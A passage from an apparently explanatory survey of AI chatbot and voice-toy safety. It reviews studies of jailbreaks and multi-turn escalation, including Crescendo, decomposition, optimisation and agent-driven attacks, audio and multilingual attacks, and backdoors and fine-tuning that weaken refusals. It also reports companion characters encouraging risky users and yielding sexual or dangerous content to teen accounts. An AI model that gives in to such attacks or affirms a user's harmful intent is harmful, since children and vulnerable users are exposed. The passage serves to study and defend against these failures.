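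A maker can instead allow the game and limit what the characters tell the child. Maple and colleagues' scoring rules take roughly this approach. They include separate scores for whether a reply presents harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help, and a neutral story without usable instructions can pass in most categories. A tale in which the ship's cook relights the lamp would pass, but one with step-by-step directions would not. The line is harder to draw for a six-year-old, who may copy the cook.

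In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) argue that a world of only inoffensive characters would lack depth. They do not want platforms to eliminate all unsafe conversations, but they worry that a fictional villain may also give real criminal advice.

Researchers put 5,000 questions to characters on each of 16 platforms. On average, the characters gave unsafe replies to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for general models. Even on platforms that did not permit adult content, characters gave unsafe replies to 46% of the questions about it. Role-play can't account for the whole gap, because many platforms use models adapted to stay in character and talk more freely.

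Villains and criminals also gave unsafe replies much more often than the average character on their platform, while child characters gave them less often. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei, Zhang and Tyson suggest that strict limits could make popular characters less appealing, which would give platforms a commercial reason to keep the limits loose. The correlation does not prove this, since users may simply enjoy villains.

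A character can also do harm by being too supportive. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers played users with different problems on Character.AI and judged just over a third of the replies harmful. Harmful replies were most common when a character mirrored and encouraged a user who had expressed a risky intention or a harmful belief. Saying no seems out of character for an affectionate persona, so this looks like another case of competing objectives, even though the user has not asked for anything forbidden.

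*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared four companion apps with four general models, using simulated users in a crisis. With a simulated 13-year-old girl, testers counted an average of 9.5 warning signs per conversation on the companion apps at an earlier stage of the crisis and 16.0 once she had begun to plan. The general models averaged 6.2 at both stages. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), 83.58% of the seven-turn companion conversations that became unsafe did so only after the first reply.

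### Common Sense Media's tests of companion apps

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of the American teenagers surveyed had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social purposes, including role-play, friendship and romance.

In April 2025, the group published its assessments of several companion apps, including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, with advice from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced that all such apps posed an "unacceptable" risk to anyone under 18. For Character.AI, the only one of the platforms that admitted teenagers, testers used accounts modelled on both teenagers and adults. They looked for five kinds of harm:

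- harassment and violence;
- manipulation and other mistreatment within a relationship;
- false information;
- verbal abuse and hate;
- drug abuse and self-harm.

Character.AI refused many of the requests that testers typed from the teenage accounts, but Common Sense Media still obtained sexual content and dangerous advice. In one test, a tester using an account modelled on a 17-year-old proposed a role-play with a part for each side, and the character gave a sexual reply. The limits were weaker in voice conversations, where some testers found that protections for teenagers seemed to disappear entirely. The company seems to have built a safeguard for text and not properly extended it to speech. Role-play alone does not explain the difference, because the characters were available in both modes.

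Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that, in tests involving the most serious category of sexual content, some companions repeatedly expressed reluctance but continued after very little prodding. This resembles Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that the harm still registered inside their models but no longer influenced the reply.

The testers were looking for failures and reported examples instead of success rates, so their results show that these failures were possible and easy to repeat, but not how often a teenager who wasn't looking for them would run into one. Common Sense Media acknowledged that role-play and shared storytelling could encourage creativity, but concluded that users could not get these benefits without the risks, because the same characters would talk about almost anything.

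The companies did not dispute particular results. According to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025), Character.AI's head of communications, Chelsea Harrison, said the company took safety seriously and had added a system to detect and prevent conversations about self-harm. Alex Cardinell, whose company makes Nomi, replied that the app was not for anyone under 18 and condemned "inappropriate usage". But an adults-only rule protects children only if the app can enforce it, and the testers had found the age checks easy to get around.

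That September, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published another test of Character.AI, in which adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to its characters through children's accounts. In November, after lawsuits that linked the platform to teenagers' suicides, Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, according to a presentation by the researcher Michael Robb. The company had spent months adding safeguards to its characters before the ban.

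## Gradual escalation over many turns

In *CompanionSafe*, most of the conversations that turned unsafe began with a safe reply, so a test that stopped after one message would have passed them. But safety training mostly uses short examples of harmful requests and feedback on isolated replies, as Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. A child talking to a toy bear can get through 60 turns in an afternoon, and by the end the model is working from a text that looks very little like those examples.

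### How mild messages add up

The transcript that the model continues includes its own earlier replies. As with the pirate captain, a run of cheerful answers about, say, a birthday party makes a refusal less likely next. Partial refusals can have a similar effect. If the bear declines to explain candles but adds a helpful detail, that detail stays in the transcript and a later reply can build on it. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a user who keeps asking also makes the forbidden aim more prominent in the text, until the model's training to be helpful outweighs its training to refuse.

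The simplest filters check each message separately as it arrives, so they find nothing to block in "and how do you do that?" when "that" refers to something three turns back. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls the resulting failures conversational risk accumulation. Even an accurate filter cannot detect them if it scores each turn in isolation, because the evidence lies outside the message it is checking. To test filters that do keep track of a conversation, the researchers built 600 risky conversations and 600 harmless ones, matched for length and subject. Without this matching, a filter could have scored well by flagging every long conversation, or every conversation about fire.

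### Escalation, decomposition and the foot-in-the-door effect

A user can also split a forbidden request into acceptable parts, which researchers call decomposition. It is easy to confuse with escalation and the foot-in-the-door effect. A harmless example that helps to separate them is a homework app whose system prompt allows it to explain how essays work but not to write them.

A pupil who escalates asks for an outline, then keeps asking for more detail under each heading until the outline has become an essay. Each request is only slightly bigger than what the app has just done. The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich and two colleagues described in 2024. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), no single turn looks unsafe, and the harmful content appears only after the conversation has built up enough shared context. Salmani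 and Lewis report that an automated version, in which an AI model conducts the conversation, succeeded on most of its tasks in fewer than five turns.

With decomposition, the pupil asks for an opening paragraph, a closing one and a few for the middle, in any order, and pastes them together. The requests don't grow, and the app never produces the essay as a whole. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes harm split across turns in this way, with each message fairly innocent on its own. The pupil could also collect the paragraphs in separate conversations or from different chatbots, and then no transcript would contain the whole essay.

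In psychology, the foot-in-the-door effect means that people are more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. The pupil asks the app to correct a single sentence, which the rules allow, and then asks it to write the page. The corrected sentence may add nothing to the essay, but the app has now complied with one request. A common explanation for the effect is that people like to behave consistently. A language model can show the same effect without that motive, because its earlier compliance is part of the text it continues.

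Researchers don't always distinguish between these ideas. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) groups Crescendo and foot-in-the-door attacks together as attacks that develop progressively. A ten-year-old who wants an essay may well use all three tactics within a few minutes, without planning to or knowing that they have names.

The number of turns may matter less than it seems. *The Geometry of Harmfulness* reports that researchers have compressed some multi-turn attacks into a single message. If a compressed attack works just as well, its success depended on the context, not on the time spent building it, and a toy maker could not stop it just by limiting the length of conversations. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* instead keeps the attacker's messages unchanged and measures how much of the earlier conversation can be removed without stopping the attack.

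### The same request with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured the effect of history directly. Using GPT-5, they produced 1,500 scripts of five messages each, which began harmlessly and ended with a forbidden request. Of these, 1,000 concerned illegal activities and 500 concerned offensive content. They sent each script to seven models in full, then sent only the last message in a fresh conversation. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

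| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, last message alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
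| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case. In the illegal activities tests, it performed almost perfectly when given only the last message, but it failed a third of the time when the same message came after four milder ones.

Conversation history did not always help the attacker. It lowered the success rate for offensive content by 7.8 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 10.6 with GPT-5 Mini. Kumarappan and Mujoo take this as a sign that safety training is uneven across subjects. The earlier messages may also sometimes have revealed the user's intent. Results for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, so a model can use conversation history without becoming much easier to persuade.

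The "alone" columns don't show how the models respond to a plain request, because the last message already contained an excuse for asking. The scripts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user reacts to what the chatbot has just said. An AI judge scored the replies, though it agreed with human annotators 98% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest having the safety system check the final message again without the conversation history. That would probably have helped GPT-4o Mini on prompts about illegal activities. It would not help against decomposition, because the final message is as harmless as the others.

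*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded more often as conversations lengthened from two turns to six. Its comparison with single-message attacks is less controlled, because those attacks were generated separately. They had the same forbidden aims, but the wording differed as well as the number of turns.

### Human testers on HarmBench

Before these automated comparisons, the main evidence that multi-turn conversations were a weak point came from human testers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse. They applied four defences to a small Llama model and gave experienced testers an ordinary chat window and up to 30 minutes each per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third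 could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

The human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated, single-message attacks below 10%. The contrast was sharpest for CYGNET, a defence whose developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded against it. The testers got through on 70.4% of requests. Against the other three defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

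Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn, but the extra turns may not account for the whole gap. The comparison is between people holding conversations and programs sending single messages, and two or three people worked on some of the requests. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two rates and suggest a future experiment that limits human testers to one message. In some of the multi-turn attacks, the tester may have tried something different after a refusal, with no gradual build-up.

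Depending on the defence, a successful attack took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, about as long as a child might play with a toy. But most of these testers had already tried to break at least three leading models before release, so their results are a better guide to what a determined adult can do than to what a child will do by accident.

### Tests of newer models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares 15 commercial models using 30,090 single messages and 6,986 attacks made over a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, published it in May 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate was 18.10% for single messages and 73.35% in conversation. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 2.19% and 11.16%.

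By contrast, Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single messages. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded about 34% of the time with single messages, the fourth-worst rate of the 15 models, but only 7.89% of the time in conversation, the best rate. Someone choosing a model for a toy from the single-message results would have rejected the one that best resisted attacks over several turns. Settings also affected the results. In conversation, 88.30% of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded, but only 43.47% did when the testers switched on its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it replies.

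The two tests used different attacks, so the gaps between them, unlike Kumarappan and Mujoo's figures, do not isolate the effect of conversation history. Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and filters that a product would add, and they deliberately included difficult prompts. Crescendo-style escalation was the least successful of the five conversational strategies they compared, at 20.04%, and role-play was the most successful, at 29.89%.

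*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small experiment from two months earlier, found little sign that models' refusals weaken gradually. An attacking model held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused a request in the first round but accepted it in the second because the attacker had presented it differently. In the other conversations, the models mostly settled into firm refusals by rounds six to ten.

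Fifteen conversations are too few to show that current models resist sustained pressure. The attacking model was also poorly suited to long conversations. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and during development he noticed that such attackers tended to drift from their goal in long exchanges. In three rounds it refused to attack at all. Some of the models' apparent resistance may therefore have been due to the weak attacker.

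Salmani and Lewis followed conversations for much longer. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, which anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept trying to get either specialised medical advice or information about weapons. An automated judge marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

| Reply | Share of replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
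| 51st | 15–44% |

The ranges cover the six combinations of model and aim. Salmani and Lewis count messages from both sides, so their "depth 101" is the chatbot's 51st reply. The results for the sixth reply are fairly reliable because they come from every branch of conversation trees with two alternatives at each message. For the 51st reply, they sampled 2,500 conversations per combination. Safety began to fall after the first few messages and then declined more slowly.

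The simulated user's messages became milder over time, but the replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis therefore suspect that the conversation history made the replies worse, because the model could build on earlier requests, concessions and unsafe replies. They add that a message can look safe to the judge and still pursue a harmful aim indirectly.

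This study and Owiredu-Ashley's may disagree less than they seem to. Owiredu-Ashley ended a conversation at the first clear success, whereas Salmani and Lewis let theirs continue, so many of their late unsafe replies probably came from conversations that had already produced one. The studies also tested different models, and Salmani and Lewis used the small, cheap kind that toy makers may be tempted to choose.

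Salmani and Lewis did not include an equally long harmless conversation, so their results cannot show whether length alone would have weakened the models. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, has the same problem because it attributes the drop over several turns to longer dialogues and stronger attacks acting together. Comparing success rates across all these studies is also risky. When *MT-JailBench* (2026) gave the same attack transcripts to different judges, the success rates changed substantially because the judges disagreed about how much progress counts as success.

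### What OpenAI has reported since August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user who mentions suicide to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

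The statement describes guardrails eroding in ordinary use and mentions no attacker or trick. It fits the GPT-4o test results cited in the Raine family's complaint.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. The figure is more impressive because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures. But the company did not say how many messages counted as long.

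OpenAI's earlier tests used fixed conversations, which can't react to what the model says. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced simulated users that respond to each reply. It uses them to test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses requests that look ordinary unless read alongside earlier messages. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time.

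Newer models have not always scored better in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update to ChatGPT, reports that the self-harm score in simulated long conversations fell from 0.967 for the previous default model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy, so the share that did break one rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with real users. The results may differ because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard.

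The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. Astra also did better against attackers that adjust their approach from turn to turn, including attackers unlike those in its training.

OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models. Since August 2026 it has also published separate scores for users under 18, but it does not describe those tests as long conversations, so it is unclear how well the limits for teenagers hold up after an hour of talk. The results also apply only partly to toys. A toy maker that buys access to an OpenAI model may be using an older one, and OpenAI presents the safety summaries as a feature of ChatGPT, so toys presumably don't have them.

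### Two bears over 60 turns

Small differences in how a product behaves from turn to turn can become very large over a long conversation. In a hypothetical example, a steady toy bear has a 0.2% chance of giving an inappropriate reply at every turn. A drifting bear also starts at 0.2%, but its chance rises by 0.2 percentage points each turn and reaches 12% at the sixtieth.

The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting safely through each turn. For the steady bear this is 1 − 0.998^60, or about 11%. For the drifting bear it is 1 − (0.998 × 0.996 × 0.994 × … × 0.880), or about 98%.

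| Turns completed | Steady bear has failed at least once | Drifting bear has failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 61.3% |
| 60 | 11.3% | 97.8% |

A single-turn test cannot distinguish these two products. If testers put one question to each bear in 1,000 fresh conversations, they should expect about two failures from each, and a million conversations would only measure the same 0.2% rate more precisely. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) explains that such tests are good at finding a wording that gets past a model, but cannot show the effect of conversation history because they treat every request independently. Testing at the thirtieth turn would reveal the difference quickly. In 100 conversations with no earlier failures, the drifting bear should fail about six times at that turn and the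 steady bear probably not at all.

The drifting bear is hypothetical, and the straight-line rise in its chance of failure is probably unrealistic. The toys whose filters weakened in PIRG's tests presumably drift in a similar way, though perhaps not to the same degree.

The calculation also assumes that turns are independent, meaning that the chance of failure depends on the turn number, not on what the child and the bear have already said. In Salmani and Lewis's results, however, one unsafe reply seems to make the next more likely. If so, failures cluster in the same conversations. This affects how to interpret a score such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.901, which is measured per message. If failures were independent, about 88% of 20-reply conversations in that test would contain at least one violation. If they cluster, the true share is lower, but the affected users receive several bad replies instead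 of one. A refusal may also carry over to later turns, as it seemed to in Owiredu-Ashley's later rounds.

Children also differ in what they talk about. Suppose that 98 of every 100 conversations never come near a risky subject, and that the other two have a 10% chance of failure at each turn. The average failure rate is 0.2% per turn, the same as for the steady bear. After 60 turns, failure is almost certain in those two conversations, but only about 2% of all conversations have gone wrong, compared with 11% for the steady bear.

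Testers can avoid the assumption by counting whole conversations. *SaFeR-Steer*, for example, estimates the share of conversations that reach the eighth turn without an unsafe reply. By that turn, the steady bear would have failed in just under 2% of conversations and the drifting bear in 7%. An eight-turn test would therefore show a difference between them but give little idea of how large it becomes by the sixtieth turn.

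## Six families of attack, sorted by how they are generated

The drifting bear fails without anyone trying to make it fail, but people can also attack it on purpose, and they can produce their attacks in very different ways. Suppose a toy company finds a pirate story in its logs that got the bear to explain how to light a candle. A twelve-year-old may have thought of it in a minute, or a program may have written it after discarding 400 others that failed. The words could be identical, but the twelve-year-old will probably lose interest, whereas the program can start on the next question immediately.

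Peng and colleagues therefore sort jailbreaks by generation mechanism, the process that produces an attack. Their survey first appeared in 2024, and they have since revised it to cover work through 2026. They took the idea from *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which sorted 17 attacks into six categories and compared the attacks using 160 forbidden questions. The survey also has six families, including one for AI models that carry out attacks themselves and one for interference with a model's reasoning, both newer developments.

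| Family | What produces the attack | Weakness it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Human-crafted | A person who writes the messages | The model follows instructions and goes along with stories and roles |
| Optimisation-based | A program that scores and revises text many times | Small changes of wording can turn a refusal into an answer |
| Model-exploiting | Someone who alters the model or controls how it runs | Refusal depends on numbers and settings that this person can change |
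| Cross-modal and cross-lingual | A person or program that moves the request into an image, a sound or another language | Safety training is weaker there than for English text |
| Agent-driven | Another AI model that plans and holds the conversation | The model responds to persuasion |
| Reasoning-exploiting | A person or program that interferes with the model's intermediate reasoning | The decision to refuse depends on that reasoning |

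### Attacks that people write

The human-crafted family includes persona framings, gradual escalation such as Crescendo, encodings, word substitutions and planted examples (invented exchanges in which the model appears to have already complied). The attacker needs an idea that works but no technical access. Peng and colleagues consider this family hard to scale because coming up with ideas takes time.

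Most of these messages are in ordinary, readable language, which makes them hard to distinguish from harmless ones. A company can recognise exact copies of a prompt circulating online, but a new pirate story written as an attack looks much like one a child might write for fun.

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adapts and combines known ideas. The researchers, who work with the AI safety research group FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because developers tend to block exact copies. They then tried 1,000 random combinations on requests for help with cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

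Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced tester then chose another 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 were universal for Grok, 231 for Gemini, and none for Claude or GPT. Human-crafted attacks therefore still work very well against some leading models and poorly against others. They can also be cheap, since finding one universal combination by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

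Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards in these areas is probably weak elsewhere too, because developers have put the most effort into them. That seems reasonable, but strong safeguards in these areas don't guarantee strong ones elsewhere. A model that never helps with weapons may still tell a six-year-old too much about alcohol or romance.

An elaborate disguise can also make the model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and measured how well the jailbroken models did on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Poor answers may frustrate someone who wants technical help, but they should give a toy maker little reassurance, because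 wrong instructions for lighting a candle could be more dangerous than correct ones.

### Attacks that a program searches for

In an optimisation-based attack, a program starts with some text and a way to score it. It makes many small changes to the text, keeps the ones that bring the model closest to a forbidden reply, and repeats. This works even if nobody understands why a change helps, so the program can find weaknesses that no person would have thought of.

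Some versions take the score from calculations inside the model, which the attacker must be able to see. Others use only the model's replies, or the probabilities it assigns to words, which some services disclose. Peng and colleagues also include PAIR here, a method in which a second AI model rewrites the message after each failure. PAIR often succeeds in fewer than 20 tries.

The versions that change text piece by piece often produce near-nonsense with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. A filter can flag such text, so other versions write fluent text to avoid detection. Perplexity filters also flag harmless text by mistake, and a small child's speech might be a common cause, since a phrase like "bear bear why fire go whoosh" is also improbable.

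In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark published in May 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models, using HarmBench requests. They also measured how much time and how many tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes) each attack needed against one small Llama model. The table compares four of the attacks.

| How the attack makes its messages | Tokens per request | Time per request | Average success rate over ten models |
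|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the request into a fixed template | 889 | 15 seconds | 54.6% |
| Has an AI model rewrite it using strategies that people designed | 5,682 | 48 seconds | 66.6% |
| Has an AI model rewrite it after each failure (PAIR) | 74,162 | 112 seconds | 50.2% |
| Searches using the model's word probabilities | 444,005 | 668 seconds | 57.7% |

The probability search used about 500 times as much text as the fixed template, yet its average success rate was only three percentage points higher. The search succeeded on at least 91% of requests with six of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, but on 5% or fewer with the other four. It was also very consistent. The attack that used human strategies had the highest average success rate but was the least predictable, often succeeding on some tries and failing on others when the testers repeated it on the same question.

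Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are far more robust than older ones, and credit better safety training and testing. Their results support this for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for every recent model. Attacks on Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, succeeded 61.8% of the time on average, slightly more often than attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. A toy maker can't assume that a new model is safe, especially one that anyone can download.

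An attacker can also develop a message on a downloadable model and then send it to a closed one. When Xu and colleagues sent messages developed on other models to three smaller ones, those from the probability search succeeded 43.4% of the time. On average, PAIR's messages worked better on these smaller models than on the ones they were written for, probably because a message refined to get past a strong model's defences can easily get past a weak model's. If so, a toy that runs on a small, cheap model is vulnerable to attacks developed on much better ones.

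Newer models differ most when the attack adapts to their replies. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, gave Gemini 3 robustness scores of 94.9 out of 100 against a collection of direct jailbreaks and 96.2 against coded messages, but only 20 against PAIR. GPT-5 scored 75 against PAIR, Claude 4.5 scored 96, and Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, scored 99. Testing Gemini 3 only with a fixed list of prompts would greatly overestimate its resistance.

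A toy is harder to attack in this way than a companion app with a text box, because someone has to speak every message aloud or play a recording of it. Speech recognition would also turn a string of near-nonsense into the nearest real words, which would probably ruin the attack.

### Changes to the model itself

The model-exploiting family leaves the user's message alone and changes the model instead. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, describe three ways to do this during training:

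- A backdoor teaches the model to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger.
- Distillation trains the model to imitate another model that has no safety limits.
- Tampering alters the training data or the model's internal numbers so that it behaves well in normal use and badly in certain situations.

Peng and colleagues add methods that work while the model is running. Someone with access to the model's internal state can push the model away from refusing, as in the Llama experiment described earlier. Someone who controls how the program picks each next word can favour forbidden continuations, which keep some probability even when the model refuses.

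Success rates are less informative for this family than for the others, because someone who can retrain a model can keep training it until it stops refusing. The main obstacle is gaining control of the model or influence over its training, which a child, or almost anyone else talking to a finished toy, cannot do.

For companies that use downloadable models, access is easy and the cost can be low. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that fairly light extra training can weaken or remove a model's refusals, and that people already circulate such altered versions. The original developer has no record of what these models are asked to do, because they run on someone else's computer. A careless toy maker could download an altered version without realising it.

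A toy maker can also make a model less safe by accident, through fine-tuning. This means giving a finished model extra training, for example on cheerful conversations so that it sounds like a toy bear. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the new examples are harmless. Without any attack, the bear may then answer questions that the original model would have refused.

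When a model has been altered, the reply may be the only unusual part of the conversation. A company can look for the alteration by comparing the model with the developer's original or by testing it again after every change. Backdoors are harder to find because the model passes any test that lacks the trigger. In a voice product, the trigger might be how someone speaks. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, cites studies in which an accent or an emotional tone set off the unwanted behaviour.

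### Other languages, pictures and sound

Developers train models on text in many languages, but most of that text is in English, as are most of the examples of refusals. The model therefore understands a question in a less common language without having learned to refuse it there, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. The attacker has to do little more than translate the question. The change of language is obvious, but a filter that checks only for English words will miss it.

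This weakness has shrunk in some models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a multilingual attack succeeded on 68.5% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28% with Qwen3-235B, 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2% with o1-mini. Some of the toys that NBC News tested switched to Mandarin without warning. If a toy's filters cover only English, such a switch could disable them without the child doing anything to cause it.

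Words inside an image can also get past safety measures designed for typed text. Peng and colleagues report high success rates with this method against several downloadable models. It can be used against a homework app that accepts photographs, but not against a plush bear without a camera.

Sound matters most for toys. Some newer models process speech without first turning it into text, so accent, emotion and background noise can influence the reply. Feng and colleagues tested ten downloadable models of this kind with 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The table gives the average share of requests the models answered.

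| How the testers presented the request | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Plainly | 7.1% |
| Hidden among harmless material | 16.5% |
| As an explicit spoken jailbreak | 17.6% |
| In a story or role-play | 37.6% |
| With several kinds of sound processing, such as changes of pitch or added noise | 22.3% |
| In several different voices, accents, emotions and languages | 45.8% |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because, for these, the testers made several versions of each request and counted a success if any version worked. The last row also includes changes of language, so part of the effect may come from weak safety training in those languages rather than from the sound of the voice. The result for stories has neither complication, and it shows that the weakness to fiction carries over from text to speech.

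In *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for audio models, OpenAI's systems refused between 97% and 99% of spoken jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. The jailbreaks came from an earlier paper that had used them successfully on GPT-4o, so OpenAI's high scores may reflect fixes for these known attacks more than general resistance. All these models are now old, but the low Gemini scores are a concern because sellers of several toys have claimed to use Gemini.

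*AHELM* also found that GPT-4o refused almost the same share of the jailbreaks whether it received the sound or only a transcript. It refused 99.4% when it processed the sound and 98.9% when separate speech recognition software supplied a transcript, a setup many toys use.

### Which of these weaknesses apply to voice toys

For a six-year-old, most spoken jailbreaks matter less than whether the model detects that it is talking to a young child. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, wrote 70 everyday questions that are fine for adults but risky for children, such as how to make a bonfire in the yard. They generated each question in a child's voice and an adult's, then examined two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio.

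In the first stages of processing, both models had information from which the researchers could tell a child's voice from an adult's. This information faded when the models began to work out what the question meant, and by the later stages the researchers could do little better than guess. But when the speaker began the recording by stating their age, the models processed a six-year-old's question differently from a thirty-year-old's.

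That is a missing safeguard, not a jailbreak, because nobody has tried to get around anything. It suggests a toy maker should state the child's age in the system prompt and not rely on the model to detect it from the voice. But the evidence is limited to two models and synthetic voices, and real children mumble, shout and leave out words in ways that a commercial voice generator probably does not.

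These three studies all tested models, not toys. The closest evidence from a product is Common Sense Media's test of Character.AI, where protections for teenagers seemed to disappear in voice conversations, but the testers could not see why. Several plausible weaknesses of toys remain conjectures:

- An excited or frightened child might get less careful answers than a calm one. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that emotion affects some audio models, but a toy that works from a transcript loses most of that information before the model receives anything.
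- Transcription mistakes might let risky questions past a filter, but Common Sense Media did not trace any inappropriate reply to this cause.
- Speech from a television might change a toy's behaviour. Researchers have hidden instructions in background sound in experiments with audio models, but a toy's cheap microphone may lose the fine details on which some of these attacks depend.

A toy maker could check all three quite cheaply by recording the same questions in different voices, rooms and moods and comparing the replies.

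### AI models that attack other models

In an agent-driven attack, a person gives an AI model a goal, and the model plans the conversation, writes the messages, reads each reply and decides what to try next. These attacks exploit the same weakness that human attackers do, the target's willingness to be persuaded over several turns, but boredom doesn't limit how long they continue.

The best-known result comes from Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, February 2026). They used four reasoning models to attack nine target models. Each attacker tried to get each target to fulfil 70 harmful requests, in ten-turn conversations. Three AI models, two of them also targets, scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

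Hagendorff and his co-authors report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once. Each request was tried 36 times, once for each pairing of an attacker with a target. Peng and colleagues repeat the figure without explaining what it is a share of, so a reader could easily mistake it for the share of attacks that worked.

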